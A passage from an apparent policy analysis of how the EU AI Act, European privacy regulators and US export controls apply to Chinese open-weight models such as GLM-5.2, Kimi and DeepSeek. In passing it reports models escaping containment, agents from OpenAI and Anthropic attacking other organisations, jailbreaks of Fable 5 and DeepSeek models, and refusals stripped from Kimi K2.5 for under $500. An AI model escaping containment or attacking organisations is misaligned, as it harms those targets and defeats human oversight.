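The last row uses Z.ai's figures for GLM-5, which also apply to GLM-5.2 if Z.ai built it on the same pretraining run. In that case the Commission would treat the two as one model and count all the compute used for both. The total includes compute for fine-tuning and for generating any private synthetic data, including discarded samples. GLM-5.2 would exceed the threshold if this extra compute came to about 46 per cent of the compute used in the original training. Only Z.ai can calculate the total properly, and the guidelines allow its estimate to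 be off by 30 per cent.

Kimi K2's figures are a poor guide to its successor, K3. A model crosses the threshold when its active parameters (in billions) multiplied by its training tokens (in trillions) exceed about 1,667. If Moonshot trained K3 on as many tokens as GLM-5, K3 would be over the threshold with 59 billion active parameters. With 40 trillion tokens, 42 billion would be enough. K3 could well be over, since it is much more capable than K2, but capability alone doesn't prove that it is.

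Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, weakens the link further. The developer has to count the compute used to generate private training examples, but not the compute used to train the model that produced them. A company can therefore benefit from an expensive model's abilities while staying under the threshold.

### How the Commission can designate a smaller model

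The Commission can designate a model below the 10^25 compute threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, a group of 60 outside experts it appointed in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The extra duties begin when the developer learns of the decision, and the developer must wait six months before asking for a reassessment.

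The criteria, in an annex to the Act, include benchmark results, the size of the model and its reach in Europe. Benchmarks work well for open models because the AI Office can run the weights itself. Reach is harder to measure. The Act presumes a high impact when a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, but nobody has to register to run a downloaded copy.

The standard also changes over time, because the Commission compares a model with the best ones at the time rather than with a fixed level of danger. GLM-5.3 came close to Anthropic's Mythos Preview at building exploits, but only about four and a half months after Anthropic announced that model. A developer that always stays a few months behind could argue that its models never match the most advanced. Yet a model that can attack hospitals remains just as dangerous to them after a closed model surpasses it.

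The Commission can designate a model for its impact as well as its capabilities. An open model that attackers can run without supervision might have more impact than a stronger closed one. The argument for designating such a model seems sound, but a developer could challenge it in court.

### Who answers for a derivative

Someone who modifies a model may also become a provider. The European Commission thinks they should count as one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rule of thumb is that the modification must use more than a third of the original model's compute.

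For DeepSeek-V3, the one-third threshold is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The guidelines also show how to estimate compute from hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. One example uses Nvidia's H100 chip running at 50 per cent of its peak of 989 trillion operations a second. At that rate, reaching the threshold would take about 615,000 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost more than $1.2 million.

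Removing safeguards costs far less. The team that stripped most of the refusals from Kimi K2.5 spent under $500. At the same price per chip-hour, $500 buys 250 chip-hours, or about 4.4 × 10^20 FLOP. That is roughly 1/2,500 of the compute needed to make someone the provider of a modified DeepSeek-V3.

If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, the guidelines lower the threshold to a third of 10^23 for a model without systemic risk. The $500 job would still use only about 1/75 of that.

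The rule makes sense for a hospital that adapts a model to its own paperwork, and it also does not cover most commercial derivatives. Thomson Reuters, for example, would become the provider of its Qwen-based model only if it had done an enormous amount of extra training. Even then, its duties would cover only its changes, unless the original model posed systemic risk.

But compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk. Someone who removes a model's refusals may greatly increase the danger with almost no compute. The one-third figure in the guidelines is "indicative", so the European Commission could argue that such a person has significantly changed the model's systemic risk and is therefore a provider. That argument is harder to make because the Commission tells developers, in its published answers to common questions, that modifiers become providers only in exceptional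 cases, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute.

In the guidelines, the Commission justifies the rule by saying that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change a model's systemic risk. This implies that the developer can foresee the effects of a small one, and it is well known that people strip safeguards from open models. So if GLM-5.2 counted as a systemic-risk model, Z.ai would have to plan for stripped versions in its risk assessment. If it didn't, neither Z.ai nor the person who removed the safeguards would have any duty under these rules to consider the result.

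### Tencent's exclusion of Europe

A developer can also try to avoid the Act by keeping its model out of the EU. Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat, has done this with open-weight models in its Hunyuan family. The licence for Hunyuan-A13B, released in June 2025, doesn't apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea, and it forbids anyone to use the model there.

Suppose an American company builds a customer-service assistant on an open Chinese model and sells it in Spain. The European Commission would treat the model as having entered the EU market along with the assistant. The Chinese developer would normally be the provider, even if it had never dealt with anyone in Spain. But if the developer has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", the American company becomes the provider instead.

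That company would then need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content for a model it didn't train. It would also have to write the technical documentation, since a licence that excludes Europeans can't really be called open-source. It could do little of this without Tencent's help, and it would be breaching Tencent's licence. In practice, the rule discourages companies from bringing Hunyuan into Europe.

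The same should apply to a company in Munich that downloads Hunyuan and builds it into a tool for its own staff, because the Act counts first use within a company as putting a system into service. A private person who experiments with the model at home breaks the licence but probably has no duties under the Act.

A licence term that bars European use may not be enough to keep a developer outside the Act if Europeans can still download the files. The guidelines don't mention blocking European internet addresses. A court might require more than a licence term from a developer that knew its model was popular in Germany.

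The rule helps enforcement because it moves the duties from a company in Shenzhen to one that sells or works in the EU and has something to lose there. But it also gives developers an easy way to avoid those duties. If the EU pressed DeepSeek hard, DeepSeek could copy Tencent's sentence into its next licence. European companies would then lose legal access to the new model, though anyone willing to ignore the licence could still use it.

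### What the Commission can order

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require developers to reduce risks, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the Commission has also opened a complaint channel for the public, another for companies that build on a model, and a confidential one for whistleblowers. A German firm that built its product on Qwen could use the company channel to report that information about the model is missing.

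The Commission can easily send information requests, and it can fine a company that refuses to answer or gives a misleading reply. These requests are also the only way to learn some things that can't be determined from a model's weights, such as the total training compute. A Chinese developer may reply that Chinese law limits what it can give a foreign authority. If it has no business in Europe, it may not reply at all.

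**Evaluation** is the only power that open weights make easier to use. The AI Office needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed model properly, but it can download GLM-5.2, remove the refusals and test the result without asking anyone. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also evaluate models before release, when a bad result could still stop publication. For that, the AI Office would need the developer to hand over the weights.

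**Orders to reduce risk** can affect only what the developer still controls, which is its own service and its next release.

**Restriction and recall** are weaker than they sound. Under the guidelines, the Commission requests these measures from providers. Z.ai could delete its own download pages, but a permissive licence would let everyone else keep sharing their copies. Someone who uploads an unchanged copy isn't obviously a provider, since they neither developed the model nor released it under their own name. The same goes for a European cloud company that runs GLM-5.2 for its customers under Z.ai's name.

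The Commission would probably have to persuade Hugging Face to remove the files or use another law, such as the EU's rules for online platforms. Either approach might well work, because Hugging Face has an office in Paris and little reason to fight over one model.

A developer's own app or paid service is more exposed, and Italy's privacy regulator has already acted against DeepSeek's app.

### A fine for Z.ai

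The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent of Z.ai's 2025 revenue of $105 million is $3.15 million, so the €15 million limit applies. At $1.15 to the euro, that is about $17 million, or 16 per cent of Z.ai's revenue.

The fixed limit sets the maximum fine for any company with a turnover below €500 million, which makes the maximum proportionally harsher for start-ups. For larger companies, the percentage sets the maximum. Alibaba's revenue was about $137 billion in the year to March 2025, so its maximum fine would be around $4.1 billion. Actual fines can be lower, and the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. It may also reduce a fine for a company that has honoured commitments under an approved code of practice.

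If Z.ai refused to pay, the Commission could enforce the fine within the EU much like a court judgment, under Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. National authorities would confirm that the Commission's decision is genuine, and local officers could then seize the company's property.

European officers would need to find assets to seize. Z.ai might have money in a European bank account, or European customers might owe it money that a court could redirect. But customers who pay in advance by card leave little to seize. Z.ai's shares trade in Hong Kong, where European officers can't seize anything, though a large unpaid fine might worry its investors.

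Alibaba is easier to reach because it runs cloud data centres in Frankfurt, and the Commission already supervises its shopping site AliExpress under the EU's platform rules. Moonshot could also become easier to reach if its hosting talks with American cloud companies lead to a deal, because a European court might then be able to seize money that a cloud company's EU subsidiary owed Moonshot.

A developer that sells almost nothing in Europe can ignore a fine, but it must then stay out of the European market until it pays.

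### Whom the AI Office has approached

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the small Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reports that more than 30 companies received them. Some requests covered the safety of the most advanced models. Others covered copyright and transparency, and went especially to companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the AI Office or had published no summary of their training content.

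Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told the scientific panel in October that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world, Constantin reports. Chinese developers would fit that description, and some would also be obvious candidates for the copyright requests. But OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be the only publicly named recipients, so outsiders can't tell whether any Chinese company received a request.

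The two American companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the office asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether this had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. Formal proceedings could begin in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson quoted in Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) would confirm only that officials were assessing the replies.

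It makes sense to begin with these two companies because their agents had attacked other organisations. They also sell a great deal in Europe and reply to correspondence. A Chinese developer that ignored the AI Office would be a better test of the Act's reach.

Signing a code of practice is the simplest way for a developer to show that it complies. The first list of signatories to the general-purpose AI code, which the Commission published in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and France's Mistral but none of the four big Chinese developers. Signing is voluntary, and companies that don't sign can prove compliance in other ways, though they should expect more questions from the AI Office. A newer code on labelling AI-generated content has more than 180 signatories, according to 高, who names OpenAI but no Chinese company.

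The AI Office is also small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that 36 people work in the unit that evaluates models. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* puts the number working on AI safety at 40, which matches a *New York Times* figure cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The AI Office can examine a few of the most capable Chinese models closely, but it can't keep up with the hundreds in Alibaba's Qwen family, let alone their derivatives.

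Members of the European Parliament have complained about the pace of enforcement. Axel Voss, a German conservative, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, objected that the EU had learned of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post. A Chinese developer with no European office would have even less reason to notify the EU of such an incident before making it public.

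### What Europe would lose by restricting Chinese models

The Commission's strongest practical threat is to keep a developer out of the European market, but much of the harm would fall on European companies. Chinese open models are far cheaper than the best American ones, and most EU respondents to Artificial Analysis's survey were willing to use them, but good figures on actual European use are scarce. *Fears grow over companies' use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) reports that regulators worry about companies unknowingly adopting Chinese AI within "open-source" software. A survey of willingness to use Chinese models would not measure this unknowing use.

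Europe has its own open models, notably Mistral's, but they get far fewer downloads than Chinese ones. The Commission wants Europe to depend less on American technology, so after the suspension of Fable 5 it will hesitate to ban Chinese models, which are the cheapest substitute.

Economic worries already affect enforcement in general. Uuk summarises *New York Times* reporting that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues haven't decided whether to regulate AI more strictly, partly because of what it might cost if other countries don't follow. If hundreds of European firms had built a Chinese model into their products, the Commission would probably start by requesting documents and restrict the model only after something went badly wrong.

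## Actions against DeepSeek's app in Italy, Germany and South Korea

National regulators acted against DeepSeek's own chatbot well before the European Commission could fine anyone under the AI Act. Privacy regulators in Italy, Germany and South Korea used data protection law, and an Italian consumer authority used rules on unfair business practices.

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers any company that offers services to people in the EU, even if it has no office there. If a company has its European headquarters in an EU country, it deals mainly with that country's regulator. DeepSeek has no European headquarters, so each national authority can act against it separately.

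### Italy's privacy order

On 28 January 2025, less than two weeks after DeepSeek released its app worldwide, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the company what personal data it collected, from where, for what purpose and on what legal basis, and whether it kept the data in China. The Garante also asked about the data used for training, according to its announcement, *IA* (Garante privacy, 2025).

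DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, did not plan to, and was not subject to the GDPR. It also said it had removed its app from the Italian app stores. Reuters' *DeepSeek cannot be accessed on Apple and Google app stores in Italy* reported the same day that the app seemed to be unavailable in both stores.

The Garante called this answer entirely insufficient in *Artificial Intelligence* (Garante privacy, 2025), the press release announcing that it had blocked DeepSeek. Its order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (Garante privacy, 2025), explains that the GDPR applied because DeepSeek's website still worked in Italy and existing users could log in. New registrations were restricted, but DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks for that.

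The Garante found that DeepSeek had no representative in the EU, had published its privacy policy only in English, and had not given a specific legal basis for each use of personal data. It also objected to the storage of data in China and to DeepSeek's failure to answer its main questions.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy immediately. A chatbot can't answer a question without processing it, so DeepSeek could hardly comply without cutting off its Italian users. But the Garante addressed the order only to DeepSeek's two companies, in Hangzhou and Beijing, and didn't tell Italian internet providers to block the website. Cutting off access therefore depended on DeepSeek obeying a law that the company said didn't apply to it.

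DeepSeek doesn't seem to have obeyed the order. On 10 December 2025, more than ten months later, officials from Italy's competition authority, presumably in Italy, messaged the chatbot and got a reply in Italian. In its published decision, the authority also treats the service as one that Italians were still using.

The Garante had warned that disobeying the order could lead to fines and criminal penalties, but DeepSeek has no offices outside China, so Italy would have had trouble enforcing either. The Garante also opened a full investigation but doesn't seem to have announced a result.

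### Italian warnings about false answers

Italy's competition authority, AGCM, also enforces consumer law. In April 2025 it opened a case against DeepSeek for failing to warn users properly about hallucinations, which are false or invented answers (AGCM, 2025). At the time, the chatbot told Italian users, in English, that its answers were AI-generated and "for reference only".

DeepSeek cooperated this time. It asked to see the case file, attended a hearing in September and offered commitments, which it revised twice. AGCM made them binding on 16 December 2025 and closed the case without deciding whether DeepSeek had broken the law. Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI 'hallucination'* (2026) reported the decision when it became public in January.

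DeepSeek promised to:

- show a permanent warning in Italian below the chat box and on the registration page;
- add another warning to answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance;
- translate its terms of use into Italian and show them by default to users with Italian internet addresses;
- reduce hallucinations by filtering its training data, training its models further and letting them consult current sources.

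DeepSeek had 90 days to carry out these measures and 120 days to report back. If it broke its promises, AGCM could fine it between €10,000 and €10 million and, for repeated violations, suspend its business for up to 30 days. The Italian warnings were in place by 30 April 2026, according to AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks* (2026). AGCM had closed similar cases against France's Mistral and a chatbot called NOVA AI on much the same terms, so it did not treat DeepSeek differently for being Chinese.

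AGCM noted that the Italian version of DeepSeek's site would be the first adapted to a particular country. This is a real change, since DeepSeek had denied being in the Italian market eight months before it made the offer, but translating a few pages takes little work. The promise to reduce hallucinations is more ambitious, but AGCM's decision sets no numerical target, so a breach would be hard to prove.

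The outcome is also odd, because one Italian authority had ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and another, the competition authority AGCM, then required it to give the same people better warnings. A third, the communications regulator AGCOM, argued that DeepSeek worked like a search engine and so fell under its powers. AGCM disagreed because the chatbot searches the web only if the user turns that function on. AGCOM reserved the right to bring its own case.

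### Berlin's notice to Apple and Google

The GDPR restricts sending personal data out of the EU. A company can send data to a country whose privacy protection the European Commission has recognised as adequate, but the Commission hasn't done this for China. Without that recognition, the company generally needs its own safeguards, such as special contracts with the recipient. These contracts offer limited protection if a government can demand the data anyway.

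On 6 May 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to meet these requirements, stop sending German users' data to China, or withdraw its app from the German stores. DeepSeek did none of these. Matussek reports in *Apple, Google told DeepSeek app is illegal in Germany* that Kamp decided against a fine because she couldn't enforce it in China.

On 27 June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025). Article 16 lets anyone notify a platform of content they consider illegal, and the platform must then review the notice and decide what to do. Apple and Google both run their European app stores through companies in Ireland, so they were much easier to reach than DeepSeek.

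But Apple and Google refused to remove the app. It was still in both German stores in August, according to Euractiv's *Google keeps DeepSeek on German app store, spiting data protectors* (2025). The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection says in its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, that it will use the platforms' internal complaint procedure and may then take the dispute to an outside settlement body. Neither side seems to have announced a result since.

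The legal scholar Theodore Christakis thinks Berlin was wrong to use an Article 16 notice, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns*. Such a notice doesn't oblige a platform to remove anything. It only establishes that the platform knows about the allegation, which can expose it to liability if the content is illegal. Apple and Google therefore had to judge a complicated privacy dispute themselves. Christakis would prefer a binding order under Article 9 of the same law, which a court could review, and only as a last resort against companies that won't cooperate. But Article 9 only sets the conditions for such orders, so Berlin would need to find the power to issue one in other legislation.

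Christakis also doubts that DeepSeek broke the rule that Berlin cited. Under European privacy regulators' own guidelines, a foreign company isn't making a "transfer" when it collects data directly from users in the EU. But Berlin's complaint concerns DeepSeek passing the data on to other companies in China, which may answer this objection. The Garante avoided the issue by relying on other parts of the GDPR, such as the duty to appoint a representative. Berlin's case might have been stronger if it had done the same, although Apple and Google could still have refused.

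### South Korea's suspension of downloads

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission began examining DeepSeek soon after the app launched. It concluded that fixing the privacy problems would take time and recommended that DeepSeek suspend the app in the meantime. DeepSeek agreed, and new downloads stopped at 6 p.m. on 15 February 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*. People who already had the app could keep using it, though the commission advised them not to enter personal information.

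In findings published on 24 April, the commission said DeepSeek had sent data to three companies in China and one in the United States without telling users or getting their consent. One of the Chinese companies, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a subsidiary of TikTok's owner ByteDance, received information about users' devices and networks, as well as everything they typed into the chat. Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reports that the findings may have concerned 1.5 million users.

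According to The Express Tribune, DeepSeek said it had sent this information to improve the user experience and had stopped sending the text of users' prompts on 10 April. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) reports that Nam Seok, who led the investigation, noted that ChatGPT also sends data abroad, but said DeepSeek had failed to inform users or get their permission.

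The commission recommended that DeepSeek ensure the prompts sent to Volcano were deleted, establish a legal basis for sending data abroad, publish a privacy policy in Korean, check for children's data and appoint a representative in South Korea. If DeepSeek accepted the recommendations within ten days, they would have the same force as an official order, and it would have 60 days to report on its progress. Nam said DeepSeek could then decide for itself when to resume downloads, according to Asia Business Daily.

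DeepSeek sent a formal acceptance within days, according to *DeepSeek resumes services in South Korea after privacy compliance* (Lee, 2025). The app returned to the stores on 28 April, 72 days after the suspension began, with a Korean privacy policy that named the four foreign recipients and let users refuse the transfers. Users could also have their prompts deleted and keep them out of AI training. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months, Partially Accepts Government* adds that the commission had not yet been able to verify that Volcano had deleted its copies of earlier prompts.

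Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea* (2025) marks the case as concluded on 27 November 2025. The commission reported its findings that day in the final of a government contest for good administration, so it evidently regarded the case as a success. Users got more control over their data, but DeepSeek could still send it to China.

### Why DeepSeek cooperated in some cases

| Action | Main pressure | How long it took | Change in the service |
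|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, privacy | Questions, then an order to DeepSeek | App withdrawn in a day; order issued a day later | App left Italian stores; website still answered in December 2025 |
| Italy, consumer protection | Investigation with possible fines | Eight and a half months to a decision | Warnings and terms of use in Italian |
| Germany | Non-binding notice to Apple and Google | Seven weeks from request to notice; stores then refused | None known |
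| South Korea | Suspension of downloads and a list of corrections | 72 days until the app returned | New disclosures and user controls; DeepSeek says it stopped sending prompts to Volcano |

None of these regulators had any DeepSeek property to seize. Their most effective leverage was DeepSeek's wish to keep its users, but it worked only if they didn't ask for too much. South Korea's commission let DeepSeek keep sending data to China if it told users and gave them a choice. AGCM asked mostly for clearer warnings. Berlin's regulator wanted the transfers to stop or meet European standards, and DeepSeek might have had to build a separate European service to comply. The Garante's order was stricter still, because DeepSeek could comply only by giving up its Italian users.

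DeepSeek may also have become better at dealing with regulators after the chaotic week in which its app took off. That might explain the change in Italy, but not what happened in Germany, where DeepSeek refused Berlin's request shortly after accepting South Korea's.

South Korea's commission had also shown it was willing to punish Chinese companies. In 2024 it fined the shopping site AliExpress 1.97 billion won, according to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*. DeepSeek had much less business in the country, so the threat to it was weaker, but it would still have had reason to take the commission seriously.

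No app store removed DeepSeek against the company's will in any of these cases. DeepSeek withdrew the app itself in Italy and South Korea, and Apple and Google refused to remove it in Germany. App stores may still be a useful place to enforce the law, because Apple and Google control most app downloads and have a lot to lose in Europe. They would probably obey a binding order, though nobody has tested this yet. Even then, removal would mainly stop new downloads. Existing users could keep the app, and everyone else could open DeepSeek's website in a browser.

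Blocking DeepSeek's website would require an order to internet providers, which the Garante did not issue. A block would reach users who had never installed the app. Anyone with a VPN (a service that routes traffic through another country) could get around it, but many casual users wouldn't bother. The block would not affect copies of DeepSeek's models on Hugging Face.

### Moving from the app to a local copy

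The Garante's order applies only to personal data processed "in the context of the DeepSeek service". A company in Milan could therefore download R1 and run it on its own server without breaching the order. In March 2025, while the app was unavailable for new downloads in South Korea, Goh Hak-su, the head of the country's privacy commission, said that using open-source models was "something to be encouraged". He also warned about security, according to Asia Business Daily's *Goh Hak-su, Head of the KBO Committee, "DeepSeek intends to comply with*.

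Running a local copy solves the privacy problem that concerned the regulators, because the user's prompts no longer go to DeepSeek or Volcano. A business that runs the model for its customers becomes responsible for their data, and its national regulator can inspect or fine it in the usual way. Few of the app's users could run the full R1 at home, but they could use a Western host, which would have similar duties.

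The model's safeguards are no stronger in a downloaded copy, however. CAISI was running downloaded copies when it found DeepSeek's 2025 models easy to jailbreak. A person who moves from the app to a private copy keeps those weaknesses and loses any filtering or monitoring that DeepSeek provides. They also lose the Italian warning about false answers, which is part of DeepSeek's website, not the model.

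DeepSeek's promise to reduce hallucinations is the only measure from these cases that might improve its published weights. Better training could make a future model more accurate for both app users and people who download it, but it would not directly affect whether the model helps criminals.

A local copy can also contain personal data that DeepSeek used in training. According to the Berlin commissioner's annual report, erasing a person's data from a language model may require deleting the whole model or retraining it to remove the information. If the developer has published the weights, every copy needs to be deleted or retrained in the same way.

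In January 2025, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission ordered the Chinese payment company Alipay to destroy a model for scoring customers' finances because Alipay had built it with personal information obtained without consent (PIPC, 2025). Alipay could carry out the order because it ran the model privately, whereas DeepSeek could not destroy the published copies of R1.

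## American export controls, sanctions and import powers

American trade law works mainly by restricting what Americans can do. The government can forbid American companies to supply a foreign developer, pay it or offer its products, all without the developer's cooperation. Italy lacked this advantage when DeepSeek ignored an order that only DeepSeek could carry out. But most of these American powers cover goods, technology and money leaving the United States, while an American who downloads a Chinese model is bringing something in.

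### The Entity List and Z.ai

The Commerce Department puts foreign companies on its Entity List when it considers them a threat to national security or foreign policy. Anyone who wants to send a listed company American goods, software or technology then needs a licence, which is usually hard to get. Listing places no new duties on the company, which can still sell to Americans.

The Commerce Department added Zhipu, now Z.ai, to its Entity List in January 2025, saying that the company's AI research was helping to modernise the Chinese military. The listing made American chips harder for Z.ai to buy, but it didn't stop the company from releasing GLM-5.2 seventeen months later or stop Americans from downloading it. A month after the release, Hugging Face used the model to investigate a break-in it had suffered.

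Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Commerce considered listing several more Chinese labs in 2025, and says this would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license." That overstates the legal effect, because the list governs what people send to a company, not what they receive from it. Still, an American engineer helping Z.ai run a model on new hardware might need a licence to share the technical details, and a cautious company's lawyers may tell it to avoid listed firms altogether.

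According to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), a committee of several government departments approved blacklisting DeepSeek in 2025, along with the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 others. The Trump administration then held off for fear of raising tensions with Beijing.

### Chips for the next generation of models

Export controls have more influence on future models than on existing ones. Chinese labs can't freely import the best Nvidia chips, so they have rented them in data centres abroad. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts these rentals. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, says the rule should stop companies from getting around the chip restrictions through remote access (BIS, 2026).

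The rule applies to the companies that supply and run the chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if a data centre uses them to provide "significant" computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

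On 24 November the Commerce Department put seven South-East Asian companies on the Entity List, including a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. It listed them because of a risk that they would divert AI chips to unauthorised users, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The listing was unrelated to Alibaba's Qwen models.

Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November, but one source thought the new rule could delay it until 2027. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model a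 quarter of that size.

These sources are anonymous, and the rule was a week old when they spoke. Still, chip controls are the only federal measure in force that seems likely to affect how capable the next Chinese open models are. The controls don't improve those models' safeguards, and a lab short of computing power might well cut safety testing before training.

### Why published weights fall outside export controls

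American export rules cover software and "technology" as well as physical goods, so in principle they could cover model weights. But they exclude anything its owner has published, meaning made available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says this exclusion, in section 734.7 of the regulations, reflects First Amendment values of free access to information. The exclusion also has a practical reason, since a licence requirement can't keep a publicly downloadable file from someone in Beijing.

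The US government came closest to controlling weights in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also applied to weights produced abroad on advanced chips made with American technology, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. American export controls would therefore have covered the weights of a large enough closed model that a Chinese lab trained on Nvidia chips.

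If the lab published those weights, however, the control no longer applied. The rule exempted open-weight models of any size, and closed models less powerful than the best open ones, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Each stronger open release would therefore have exempted more closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

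Dropping the exclusion for published material wouldn't help much with Chinese models. Commerce could then forbid Americans from sending Kimi K3 to Iran, but Moonshot could still publish the model in China, and a user in Texas could still download it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious one, because a lab needs them to train a model before it can publish it.

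### The order that took Fable 5 offline

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners abroad, in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

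The letter followed a report that someone had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, as saying the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic, however, said the jailbreak had exposed only a handful of minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could find.

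Commerce relaxed the order for selected users of Mythos 5 on 26 June. It lifted the rest four days later, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Bove's (2026) *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* reports that Fable 5 was available worldwide again by 1 July, after 19 days offline.

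It isn't clear that Commerce had the power to do this. Someone who uses Fable 5 never receives the weights, and Commerce had said in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software in the cloud isn't an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that authority.

Commerce might reply that a foreign lab can use distillation to copy much of a model's ability by collecting enough of its answers. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with ordinary software. A skilled engineer can, with enough work, reconstruct source code from a compiled program, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program as an export of the source. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. Controlled "technology" includes information needed to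 develop or use controlled items, and he thinks this arguably covers some of a model's answers, such as working attack code. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, but a court may never decide the question because Commerce has lifted the order.

The US government was able to withdraw two American models worldwide within hours, on doubtful legal grounds, because Anthropic ran every copy. Rozenshtein notes that export law applies more naturally to a model's weights than to access to the model, since the weights are the technology itself. But GLM-5.2's weights are already public, so the law excludes them.

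Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the order and advertised it as a model that no border could cut off. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes the release as a response to the order. Z.ai must have trained the model well before then, so only the timing and the advertising could have been a response. The advertising was accurate, though, because a similar letter to Z.ai would have had no effect on anyone who already had the file.

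### Commerce's rules on foreign technology

A separate set of Commerce rules, based on a 2019 executive order, covers technology coming into the country. Commerce can review deals in information and communications technology from a company under the control or jurisdiction of a foreign adversary, and its list of adversaries includes China. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2024) sets out the final procedures for these reviews. If Commerce finds an "undue or unacceptable risk", it can ban the deal or attach conditions.

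The definition of a transaction is broad enough to include acquiring, importing, installing or using the technology, as well as hosting an app for download. When Commerce assesses a supplier, it can also consider the laws of the country where the supplier is headquartered, according to the text of the rules on CustomsMobile. China's intelligence law could therefore count against any Chinese developer, even one with a clean record.

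In theory, then, Commerce could forbid Hugging Face to host Kimi K3, Amazon to run it for customers, and a bank in Ohio to use it on its own server. Hugging Face is an American company and would presumably comply. Most American businesses would too, because a deliberate violation can lead to a prison sentence. Private users could still download the model from foreign sites, though they would be breaking the law.

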